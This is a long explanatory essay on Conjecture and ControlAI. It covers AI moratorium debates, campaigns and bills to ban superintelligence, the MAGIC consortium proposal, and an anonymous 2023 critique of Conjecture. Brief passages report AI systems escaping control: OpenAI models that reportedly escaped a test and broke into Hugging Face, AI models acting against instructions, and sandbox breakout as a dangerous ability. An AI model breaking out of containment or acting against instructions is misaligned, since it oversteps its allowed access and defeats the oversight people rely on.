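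The best defence of safety-minded companies came from a reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, which made it far easier for campaigners to get a hearing. Without those companies, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would probably have led the field, and their leaders might have dismissed the danger as science fiction. The reader thought the benefit of these warnings outweighed the harm even if the safety-minded companies had brought superintelligence one to five years closer. Another reader answered that famous scientists already knew the arguments and would have spoken up when AI reached the same level, though that would have happened later. Nobody can know what would have happened without these companies. But the warnings mostly help if they lead someone to slow the race, so the defence depends partly on whether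 governments act.

### Whether governments could stop it

*Against an AI Research Moratorium* argues that a moratorium would reward cheats. Countries and companies could join, refuse openly, or join but continue their research in secret. Honest members would lose power to the cheats, and the most paranoid groups would end up in a hidden arms race.

How serious this is depends on how easily people could cheat. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to hide from inspectors and satellites. A small team working on more efficient training methods is much harder to detect. If such teams succeeded, a secret project would need fewer chips each year, so a treaty that limited only chips would gradually stop working. Governments would probably have to restrict some research as well, which would be more intrusive and harder to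 enforce.

Some countries might openly refuse to join a ban on building superintelligence. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate if the great powers made clear they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. That might work against a small country, but not if the United States or China refused. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* therefore recommends conditional agreements, under which no country would have to stop alone. It opposes a ban on new American data centres as unilateral disarmament.

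The usual alternative to stopping development is for American companies to race ahead of China and use their lead to make AI safe. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, estimated that this would leave only a couple of months to solve every remaining safety problem. The speaker also wanted to stop soon because nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous.

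A ban would also have drawbacks, since advanced AI might cure diseases or help with other threats to humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. This would still give up benefits that only more powerful systems could provide. One OpenAI employee opposed a pause on AI for this reason but would happily have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence.

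The ban's downside also depends on how long it lasts. A reader of Leahy's 2026 essay suggested keeping the ban until safe superintelligence was about as easy to build as the unsafe kind. Another reader replied that nobody can know how far away that is. A ban meant to last until then could become permanent, and people who expect great benefits from superintelligence would have good reason to object.

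### Whether safety advocates hid their real views

Leahy and Alfour thought other people who worried about AI were making a ban harder to achieve. They wrote that many of these people privately wanted AGI progress to stop but thought this was politically impossible, so they promoted milder measures and kept quiet about wanting a stop. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably led others to false beliefs. They said politicians and others had often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

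Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop making them more powerful if its protections aren't good enough. They accused Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, of the "loudest silence". In a reply that appears to be his, Christiano said he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he thought this would be costly and politically difficult, and wanted clearer evidence first. Another reader thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce the risk to below 5 percent. Both disagreed with Leahy and Alfour about what would work, and neither secretly favoured an immediate stop.

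The charge fits some policy advisers better. Eli Tyre, who had talked to several of them, described some who argued for regulation by warning about AI-designed biological weapons, although they worried more that AI would take over. Tyre didn't count this as lying, since they believed in both dangers and nobody had asked them to rank the two. But he worried that governments might not hear the more serious warning until it was too late.

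He also explained why advisers were cautious. Suppose some inexperienced campaigners visit a congressional office to propose licences for AI companies, and get basic facts about Congress wrong. The staff are polite but laugh about it with colleagues afterwards. Six months later, an established group proposes almost the same thing, and the staff remember the amateurs. Tyre thought this "poisoning the well" was real, but that fear of it also pressured people to hide unusual views. Such views may never become respectable if everyone waits for that before voicing them.

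Other readers of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* argued over what Jason Matheny, head of the policy institute RAND, had told a Senate committee. Senator Gary Peters had asked what risk AGI posed and how likely the risk was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, then recommended safety tests and controls on computing power. One reader thought his answer concealed how worried he was, but another thought he had been answering the part about timing.

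One reader also made a practical case for asking less of AI researchers. The reader argued that climate scientists had helped by saying publicly that climate change was a real danger, but that pressing them to support shrinking the economy had done harm. On this view, AI researchers should be open about the risk without having to endorse a pause. That is a reasonable rule for people who doubt that a pause would work, but it doesn't excuse people who want one and let others think they don't.

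Leahy and Alfour weakened their case by saying that people lied "for personal gain". As a reader pointed out, someone who seeks influence to protect everyone may be mistaken but is not selfish in the usual sense. A colleague of Christiano's added that accusing people of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because nobody can then take their words at face value. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the two writers argued that leaving things out can be lying. Buteau and Bagiński later made a narrower appeal in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, asking researchers inside AI companies who would prefer a ban to say so.

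By 2026, speaking openly seemed less risky than Tyre's advisers had feared. Several Anthropic employees got enormous media attention, according to Newport, when they wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Many of the people who called for caution in 2026 wanted to slow the race rather than end it. In July, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* came out, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers thought people could slow its development but not prevent it.

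Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This looks like the invented example of two companies that would rather slow down together than separately, though outside evaluators slow a company down only if someone acts on their findings, and the other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

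Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 3 September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Sanders's Senate office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also direct the American government to seek international agreements. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

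*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Most people would call such systems AGI, and if Brockman was right about Astra, the ban might cover a product already on sale. A broad definition leaves a larger margin for error but also means giving up more of the benefits, which could make the bill harder to pass.

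The Associated Press reported in September, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that President Trump had refused to slow AI down even as heads of AI companies asked for restraint. No global ban could work without the United States, and under a conditional agreement, other countries would have little reason to stop until the United States did. An agreement may still be possible, since Trump could change his mind or a later president could take a different position.

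## Campaigning: from policy papers to ControlAI

Conjecture's staff began taking their case to journalists, ministers and legislators in 2023, first for the company and then through ControlAI, a separate nonprofit. In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The British government opposed it, and no country had yet passed such a law.

### Public letters and the 2023 summit

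Leahy signed the two best-known public appeals about AI in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed. The Statement on AI Risk, published in May, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, perhaps because it didn't ask them to do anything. ControlAI later cited the statement in its appeal to lawmakers.

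Leahy also gave many interviews. In one, which IBTimes UK reported in *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, he repeated Conjecture's point that nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do. He also said governments should control advanced AI as strictly as they control nuclear weapons. The anonymous critics of 2023 disliked how some of the resulting articles framed the issue, but were glad that more people were hearing about the risk.

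The British government invited Leahy to the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. Less than two weeks beforehand, he warned that it might achieve very little. In *Taking control*, his colleague Andrea Miotti (2023) wrote that the summit would be insufficient if governments relied on voluntary promises from companies, adequate if they acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit AI development, and excellent if they agreed on actual limits. The governments signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they didn't agree to limit its development, so the result was less than adequate by Miotti's standard.

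### One laboratory for the whole world

The most ambitious proposal from this period was for an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described how it would work:

1. Governments sign a treaty banning anyone else from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power.
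2. They order cloud companies, which rent out most of the necessary chips, to block larger training runs, and they check each other's enforcement.
3. They keep track of advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stay outside the treaty.
4. MAGIC starts with models about as capable as existing ones and tries to make them provably safe. It builds more capable models only if it succeeds.
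5. All members share the benefits, beginning with specialised systems for problems such as finding new medicines.

The limit would be 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, therefore needed roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The limit was only about three times that, and GPT-4, which was already on sale, had almost certainly exceeded it.

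Miotti also wanted a lower threshold. Before training a model between the two thresholds, companies would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. But he admitted that experts did not know how to show this, so in practice the ban might have begun at the lower threshold. He also proposed a "kill switch", meaning arrangements that would let governments quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would hold regular drills, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

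A fixed limit would allow more capable models as training methods improved. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after four years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 16 times as much at the start. To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, MAGIC would have to cut the limit to about 6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of what GPT-3 used. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit over time, but each cut would affect more companies and be harder to enforce. Miotti's paper mistakenly warns that AGI might appear outside MAGIC if the limit were too low, when the danger is that it would be too high.

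Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that a monopoly would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas. They suggested an alternative network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would make secrets harder to keep. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and face prison if they revealed classified work. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after a safety review. These rules resemble Conjecture's secrecy rules on a much larger scale, and would leave most member states trusting work they couldn't inspect. The proposal also leaves out how members would make decisions and what would stop a powerful country from taking control of the laboratory.

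The proposal mentions cognitive emulation as one possible safe design. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that such systems couldn't compete with black boxes that had more computing power, but they wouldn't have to if only MAGIC could build advanced AI.

The proposal didn't explain how to persuade governments to agree. Miotti's timetable called for an immediate national limit, a second summit after six months to consider a treaty, and signatures from most of the major AI powers within a year. None of this happened on his terms. The European Union's AI Act did include a computing threshold, but it was ten times higher than his, and companies that cross it take on extra safety duties rather than having to stop.

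ControlAI published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. Its first phase would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, countries would build international institutions to keep the ban stable, and in the third, people would develop a science of intelligence that let them build powerful AI they could control. The plan relied less on a single computing limit because it would also forbid dangerous abilities, such as breaking out of a controlled environment. It would require reliable tests for those abilities, and it still depended on rival powers keeping an agreement for two decades.

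Both plans left room for building very powerful AI eventually. Hausenloy and colleagues described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". By 2026, ControlAI's main demand was that governments prohibit superintelligence.

### How ControlAI began

ControlAI describes Miotti as its founder and chief executive. He had been head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, according to a draft Wikipedia article. The MAGIC paper, from October 2023, names only Conjecture as his employer, but *Taking control*, which he wrote later that month, lists both organisations. ControlAI therefore began while Miotti still worked for Conjecture, and was active before the summit.

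Sources disagree about Leahy's role in founding ControlAI. An automated check from April 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* marks as confirmed that he co-founded it in November 2023, but the check relies on a single source, and Miotti was already using the organisation's name in October. When Leahy appeared on ControlAI's podcast in May 2025, the introduction to *Episode 1* called him chief executive of Conjecture and gave him no title at ControlAI. Other accounts describe him, probably correctly, as an adviser before he joined the staff in 2026. Since Miotti worked at Leahy's company, Leahy may well have helped start ControlAI, but there is no good evidence that he was formally a founder.

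Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is among ControlAI's backers, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. It is unclear how much he gave or whether Conjecture put in any money.

### Voluntary promises and deepfakes

ControlAI first campaigned against responsible scaling policies, the voluntary safety promises that Leahy and Alfour also criticised. Anthropic had adopted one in September 2023, and the British government had put the idea on the summit's agenda. ControlAI attacked the idea on a website named after it.

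Miotti's main objection was that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company building a nuclear reactor has to show in advance that the risk is low enough, but an AI company could carry on until testers found something dangerous. Nobody outside the company could enforce its promises, and it could drop them if it thought a competitor was behaving worse. He also complained that the policies didn't require a company to say what it would do after finding a dangerous ability. That was an overstatement, since a promise to stop was central to the idea, but he was right that companies could change or abandon the promise.

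ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll to show that the public was on its side. In the poll, 74 percent of British respondents wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities", and 78 percent wanted a global watchdog. Such answers show that people are worried, but respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a survey. Governments continued to rely on voluntary promises, and 16 companies signed a new set at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

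ControlAI also campaigned against deepfakes, convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people. It wanted the law to punish the companies that supply deepfake tools as well as the people who use them. In early 2024 Leahy presented regulating deepfakes as a first step towards preventing an AI catastrophe. The campaign addressed a harm people could already see, and a law making developers responsible for their models might have set a useful precedent. But the tools that make deepfakes can be far smaller than a frontier model, so governments could regulate them strictly without slowing the AI race. There is no good evidence that the campaign changed a law, and ControlAI's later statement for British lawmakers doesn't mention deepfakes.

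### Briefing British lawmakers

In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting members of Britain's parliaments individually. Its staff met each politician to explain the risk of extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement. The statement, given in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, says that specialised AI is good for growth and public services but superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They don't ask for a ban, although California Insider reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that Miotti was publicly calling for one.

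According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were in the UK Parliament, split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 were in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. ControlAI's British subscribers had also sent more than 10,000 emails, but these led to only about five to ten signatures.

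The assessment, which lgonza wrote with a co-author, calls this one of the fastest parliamentary campaigns in recent British history. Both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They disclosed this, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, including Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union. Their figures give a less flattering result if one counts only members of the House of Commons:

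| Campaign | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge, which had a wealthy chairman and a cause that most voters already supported. ControlAI's advantage came from peers, who don't face elections, and from the smaller legislatures. Its result is still impressive for such a small team, because it was asking politicians to worry about something that many of them had never heard of.

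According to the assessment, ControlAI also began with no parliamentary contacts. That may be true of the organisation, but Leahy had been meeting British policymakers on Conjecture's behalf since at least 2023. The anonymous critics had heard that this earlier work was reducing goodwill toward the safety field, and that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing among safety researchers. They gave no details because their sources wanted anonymity, so outsiders can't check the claim. The number of politicians who later agreed to meet ControlAI suggests that any damage didn't last, at least in Parliament.

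Ministers were harder to reach. Official records show that they held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favoured the technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Backbench MPs can ask questions and propose laws, but the government normally decides which laws pass. When ControlAI's list of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, the government still maintained that existing rules were enough, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

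The House of Lords later held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, much like the kill switch Miotti had proposed in 2023. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May.

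### From regulation to a ban

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking an international ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that these MPs and peers included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

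This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 earlier signatures. Butler and several others had signed the milder statement first, so ControlAI did persuade some people to go further. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The disclosure probably also made some lawmakers more willing to ask for a ban, but it came too late to affect the 125 signatures, which ControlAI had collected by May.

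The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can evade, displace or overpower the human authorities. Unlike a limit on computing power, this definition won't go out of date as training methods improve. It also excludes most ordinary AI, though it might cover an otherwise limited hacking program that could disable the police's computers.

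However, nobody can apply this test before a system exists. A company planning to train a model ten times larger than its last one can't know whether the model will be able to evade the authorities, and by the time testers find out, the company may already have broken the law. The bill therefore lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that someone could use to build superintelligence. If these include chips and large training runs, ministers will again have to decide how much computing power is too much.

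Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the next debate for 13 November.

The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the bill's fate matters less than the change in how politicians talk about AI. Governments accept higher economic costs to deal with a security threat than to regulate a new technology, and they have less patience with voluntary promises. ControlAI had encouraged this change by putting national security in its statement. But national security can also be a reason to build more AI. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helped lead the campaign, told Fortune she wanted "serious and significant investment"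 in Britain's own AI as well as protection from superintelligence. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying that Britain depended entirely on American and Chinese models.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. According to lgonza, these meetings led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Leahy also testified before the House of Commons committee on information, privacy and ethics. Hearings put the argument on the public record, but a committee can't make the government act, and no Canadian ban had followed. The German campaign had made less progress. An archived ControlAI page shows that the German statement listed one supporter and still included a sentence, apparently copied from the Canadian version,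 saying that "Canada should negotiate" a ban.

In the United States, the equivalent of just over one full-time employee had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026. Leahy had become US director in March and spent much of his time speaking to the media. According to CEOInterviews' *Connor Leahy*, he called AI systems "adversaries" rather than tools. In September he asked whether some actions AI models had taken against instructions were crimes.

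ControlAI shared a draft bill with Democratic and Republican offices. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would prohibit superintelligence but let companies keep developing other AI for defence and business. He opposed AI companies' proposals to "pace" progress, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence would be just as dangerous. That claim is probably too strong, since researchers and governments could use the extra time, but it explains why ControlAI didn't treat the companies' new caution as a victory.

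ControlAI drew its harshest public criticism over the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a conservative attack on the bill, quotes the writer Sayer Ji as saying that ControlAI drafted the bill in London and had admitted this to TIME. But in the sentence Ji quotes, TIME reported only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. ControlAI's own American draft also differs from the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause other advanced AI too.

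ControlAI was also open about its part in the British bill. Its website said it had prepared a draft with parliamentary lawyers and invited politicians to introduce it. Campaign groups often do this, though voters have good reason to ask who pays them. RedState pointed out that Tallinn had led an early investment round in Anthropic and attends its board meetings as an observer. But ControlAI is asking for a ban on superintelligence, which would apply to Anthropic too and could make his stake worth much less. A campaign for rules that only large companies could afford might instead suggest that he wanted to protect his investment.

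RedState also objected that the US Senate has no authority over the rest of the world. Miotti agreed that national laws couldn't stop another country from building superintelligence and said only international agreements could, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He wanted the United States to start with bilateral agreements. Mynet thought neither ban was likely to become law. Sanders is an independent and Casar a Democrat, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House opposed strict regulation.

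In July, members of Congress introduced a narrower proposal with support from both parties, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. Miotti had suggested something similar in 2023, but there is no good evidence that ControlAI wrote the act or persuaded its sponsors.

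## How Conjecture's work was judged, and how it ended

Two people writing anonymously as Omega assessed Conjecture in 2023, less than three years before it ended. They thought its research was poor and its chief executive unreliable, and they advised people to work elsewhere. Conjecture agreed with some of the criticism. But Omega couldn't name the sources of its most serious accusations, and barely discussed the research that other groups later found most useful.

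### Who the critics were

Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 June 2023. Its two authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They were reviewing safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, starting with Redwood Research. They said newcomers often chose employers by prominence because experienced people voiced their doubts only in private. They showed a draft to Conjecture and a small group of alignment researchers, published Conjecture's reply in full, and revised the text several times in the first week.

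Both authors hid their names because they thought signing would hurt their careers, which is plausible in such a small field. Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS and ARENA, two programmes in London that trained safety researchers, and Omega worried that people who wanted a place on them would be reluctant to criticise Conjecture.

Anonymity does little to weaken criticism that readers can check, such as a complaint that a post doesn't state its assumptions, but it weakens accusations about private conversations much more. Readers have to trust unknown authors to have picked reliable sources, who are also unknown. They also can't tell whether the authors had something to gain, and Omega warned against assuming they didn't.

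Other people had doubts about Conjecture too. One reader had been thinking of writing his own critical post about its honesty, staff turnover and overconfidence. In *Omega's shortform*, Omega looked back on the reception and regretted not having explained the purpose of the series at the start. A reader called Oli replied that he had "substantial concerns" about Conjecture but disagreed quite strongly with Omega's critique. Comments like these make it less likely that Omega's sources were a few isolated people with grudges, although in a small community several people may have heard the same stories.

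The post scored 154 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 24 on LessWrong, from a similar number of votes. The gap probably had more to do with the forums than with Conjecture, since Omega's critique of Redwood had also been far more popular on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The quality of the research

The LessWrong copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* keeps Omega's original verdict that all of Conjecture's research combined would at best match a workshop paper. Machine-learning conferences hold workshop papers to a lower standard than main-programme papers. In the revised version, Omega wrote that the research would not meet even the workshop standard. Omega complained that Conjecture's writers didn't make clear how confident they were or what evidence they had, and rarely tested their observations in other settings. Omega preferred two studies from Redwood, which had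 received similar funding and had also hired mostly people without research experience in machine learning.

Conjecture's leaders agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had said so in their November 2022 retrospective. They objected that Omega was judging plans they had since dropped. Omega replied that past work was one of the best guides to future work, and that Conjecture had published too little about cognitive emulation for anyone to judge that instead. Omega's reply was fair, since Conjecture had chosen to keep the details secret.

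Readers disagreed about individual works. One called the simulator theory the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another, who had known some of the founders at EleutherAI, thought only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, were as good as he had expected. A third said Omega had misread *Simulators*, and that the essay never claims that a model playing a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent. If that reader was right, Omega's most specific example of an unsupported claim was wrong.

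Omega's choice of examples was a bigger problem. They examined *Simulators*, the polytope study and the infohazard policy as representative examples, but mentioned the sparse autoencoder work only in passing. Within months, other groups were getting much better results with sparse autoencoders, which later became a standard tool. Omega could hardly have known this in June 2023, when the first report on the autoencoder work was six months old, but it is a reason to be cautious about early verdicts on exploratory research.

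### How much a lack of results proves

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote the most detailed reply to Omega. He agreed that Conjecture's output had not been very impressive, but said it was doing "hits-based" research, trying many ideas in the hope that one would be a great success. Most such projects fail, so he thought people should judge a group by how it chooses its projects and responds to failure. He was encouraged that Conjecture had responded to its slow start by switching to projects of about two weeks.

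Another reader objected that anyone can claim to be doing hits-based research. A funder still needs some reason to expect a hit, and past results are an obvious place to look for one.

Both seem to have had a point, judging by a rough calculation. Suppose a good research group has a 10 percent chance of an important result from each project, and a mediocre group has a 2 percent chance. After ten independent projects, the good group has a 35 percent chance of having found nothing, compared with 82 percent for the mediocre one. If you had first thought a group was equally likely to be either, ten failures should lower your estimate that it is good from 50 percent to about 30 percent, which is a reason for caution but not enough to dismiss the group.

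Much therefore depends on what you already thought of the group. Omega pointed out that Paul Christiano had produced important research before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and said they knew of nothing comparable from Conjecture's leaders. One reader, a soil scientist, answered that his boss was not an academic and didn't need to be, because the boss's job was to find money and deal with outsiders. Omega replied that the problem was the lack of any senior technical expert on the team, not just Leahy's background. Another reader thought Beren Millidge was such an expert, but Millidge had reportedly just left.

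### Growth before results

Omega also disputed both of Conjecture's reasons for growing so fast, from nothing to at least 22 staff between 2021 and 2022. As Omega understood it, Conjecture thought its results were good for such a young company and that more people would let it test more ideas. Omega said $10 million and twenty staff were about the most they would want anyone to put into pure speculation.

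One reader defended the growth, saying that a company trying to stay just behind the state of the art needs a lot of engineers. Another, who had wondered why Conjecture was growing, replied that fast hiring often weakens a start-up's culture, and feared that this would make Conjecture's secrets less secure. A third thought Conjecture needed even more staff and money, because dividing a black box into smaller, more trustworthy parts might be one of the few useful things left to do when AGI arrived.

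Omega also thought Conjecture might fail to find a successful product and turn to building larger language models, which would add to the AI race. There is no good evidence that this happened. In its last years the company mostly built software around existing models.

### Whether Leahy was reliable

The easiest charge to check is about the copy of GPT-2 that Leahy announced as a student in 2019. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Leahy reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard test. OpenAI's model of the same size had scored 18.34, and even OpenAI's smallest version, with less than a tenth as many parameters, had scored 29.41. Leahy later admitted that he had mixed his training and test data, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and published samples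 from a half-trained model.

Omega thought this showed a lack of care about accuracy and saw no sign that he had changed much since. After Conjecture complained, Omega made it clearer that he had admitted the mistakes. He was a student at the time and corrected them publicly, so they are weak evidence of how he would run a company several years later.

Omega also criticised Leahy for changing his mind about openness. He had planned to release his GPT-2 copy, then delayed it, then helped EleutherAI release much larger models, and then adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company. Omega thought he might change his mind again, and offered the cynical interpretation that he had favoured openness when it brought him money and status, and secrecy when he worked with more cautious people. One reader called this a poor criticism that would discourage people from admitting they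 had been wrong. Omega replied that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other with no substantial new evidence and little public explanation. But EleutherAI had said in 2021 that it would withhold an unprecedented model, so his earlier position was not quite as extreme as Omega suggested. Omega's stronger point was that nothing legally bound Conjecture to its secrecy policy.

A more substantial charge was that Leahy had helped speed up the AI race through EleutherAI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had been active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as Omega understood it, recruited much of his first team there. His company raised $100 million and became known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. CoreWeave, which had lent EleutherAI its processors, used the group's models to sell a text-generation service. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately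 warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open collective would be hard to control. Leahy didn't run Stability AI, and Mostaque might have found his staff elsewhere. But after Hendrycks's warning, EleutherAI's leaders should not have been surprised that other people used the community for their own purposes.

Omega's most serious accusation was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. Their evidence about investors came from private conversations, and others with private sources contradicted it. They also said Conjecture had presented itself to government officials as a group of experts with high standing in the safety field. When a reader asked what they meant by "experts", Omega answered that Conjecture's staff were not on the level of leading researchers at groups such as Redwood and ARC, mainly because Conjecture's research was poor.

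A researcher at the academic centre CHAI thought this was the wrong test. In his view, someone who advises a government on AI safety needs to have thought deeply about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinions in the field. He thought Leahy did fairly well on all of these, and that the number of people clearly more expert was closer to ten than to a hundred. So Omega's charge of dishonesty on this point depends largely on their low opinion of the research. It would have been worse if Leahy had told officials that the whole field agreed with his more controversial views, but Omega didn't clearly accuse him of that.

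### The risks of speaking out

Omega feared that Conjecture's warnings to politicians and journalists were alarmist and might make them less willing to listen to anyone else. Omega advised the company not to act alone. This concern is related to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five groups are each considering a campaign that would do harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it would help. If they decide independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. The more groups there are, the more likely someone is to make the mistake, so each has a reason to consult the others first.

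An organisation can consult others without waiting for everyone to agree. One reader asked what was wrong with raising the alarm if the situation really was alarming, and found it ironic that effective altruists worried about the unilateralist's curse after supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose decisions to build AGI affected everyone. Another asked whether Omega's sources on policymakers were parliamentary aides or strangers from a chat server, and said that quoting Leahy usually improved newspaper articles. A third thought Conjecture deserved credit for publicly calling for an end to frontier AI development. A later commenter listed it among the few organisations that had openly criticised AI companies when they had little to gain by it.

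Conjecture suspected that a disagreement about strategy was turning into an attack on its reputation. It had opposed the release of GPT-4 and was concerned that ARC, which had tested the model before its release, had helped make it look safe. Omega denied being influenced by these positions and called Conjecture's views on ARC reasonable. Conjecture's suspicion is still understandable, since Omega recommended jobs on the alignment teams of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies Conjecture most wanted to stop.

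Conjecture also asked Omega to rewrite the critique as a list of questions, and proposed a questionnaire about safety plans for every AI organisation to answer. It offered to debate anyone in public. Omega declined to rewrite the critique and said they didn't have time for a debate. The questionnaire was a good idea because it would have let outsiders compare Conjecture's plans with its rivals', but it would not have settled disputes about private conversations.

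### Whether to work there

In the original version, Omega advised people against working at Conjecture. Four days later they softened this to say they would generally recommend most other AI safety organisations above it. They thought it might suit a few people who were excited by cognitive emulation, could work with little guidance, and were confident they could resist any pressure to make AI more powerful. They also advised donors not to give Conjecture more money until it changed how it was governed.

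Hobbhahn at first said that a public warning like this needed very strong evidence. The reader who had challenged him about hits-based research replied that organisations have every reason to praise themselves, while few people gain anything by criticising them. The reader added that organisations will correct mistakes that make them look bad but may ignore mistakes in their favour, so newcomers will hear too much praise if people demand more evidence for warnings than for recommendations. Hobbhahn was persuaded, though he would still have worded the advice more cautiously.

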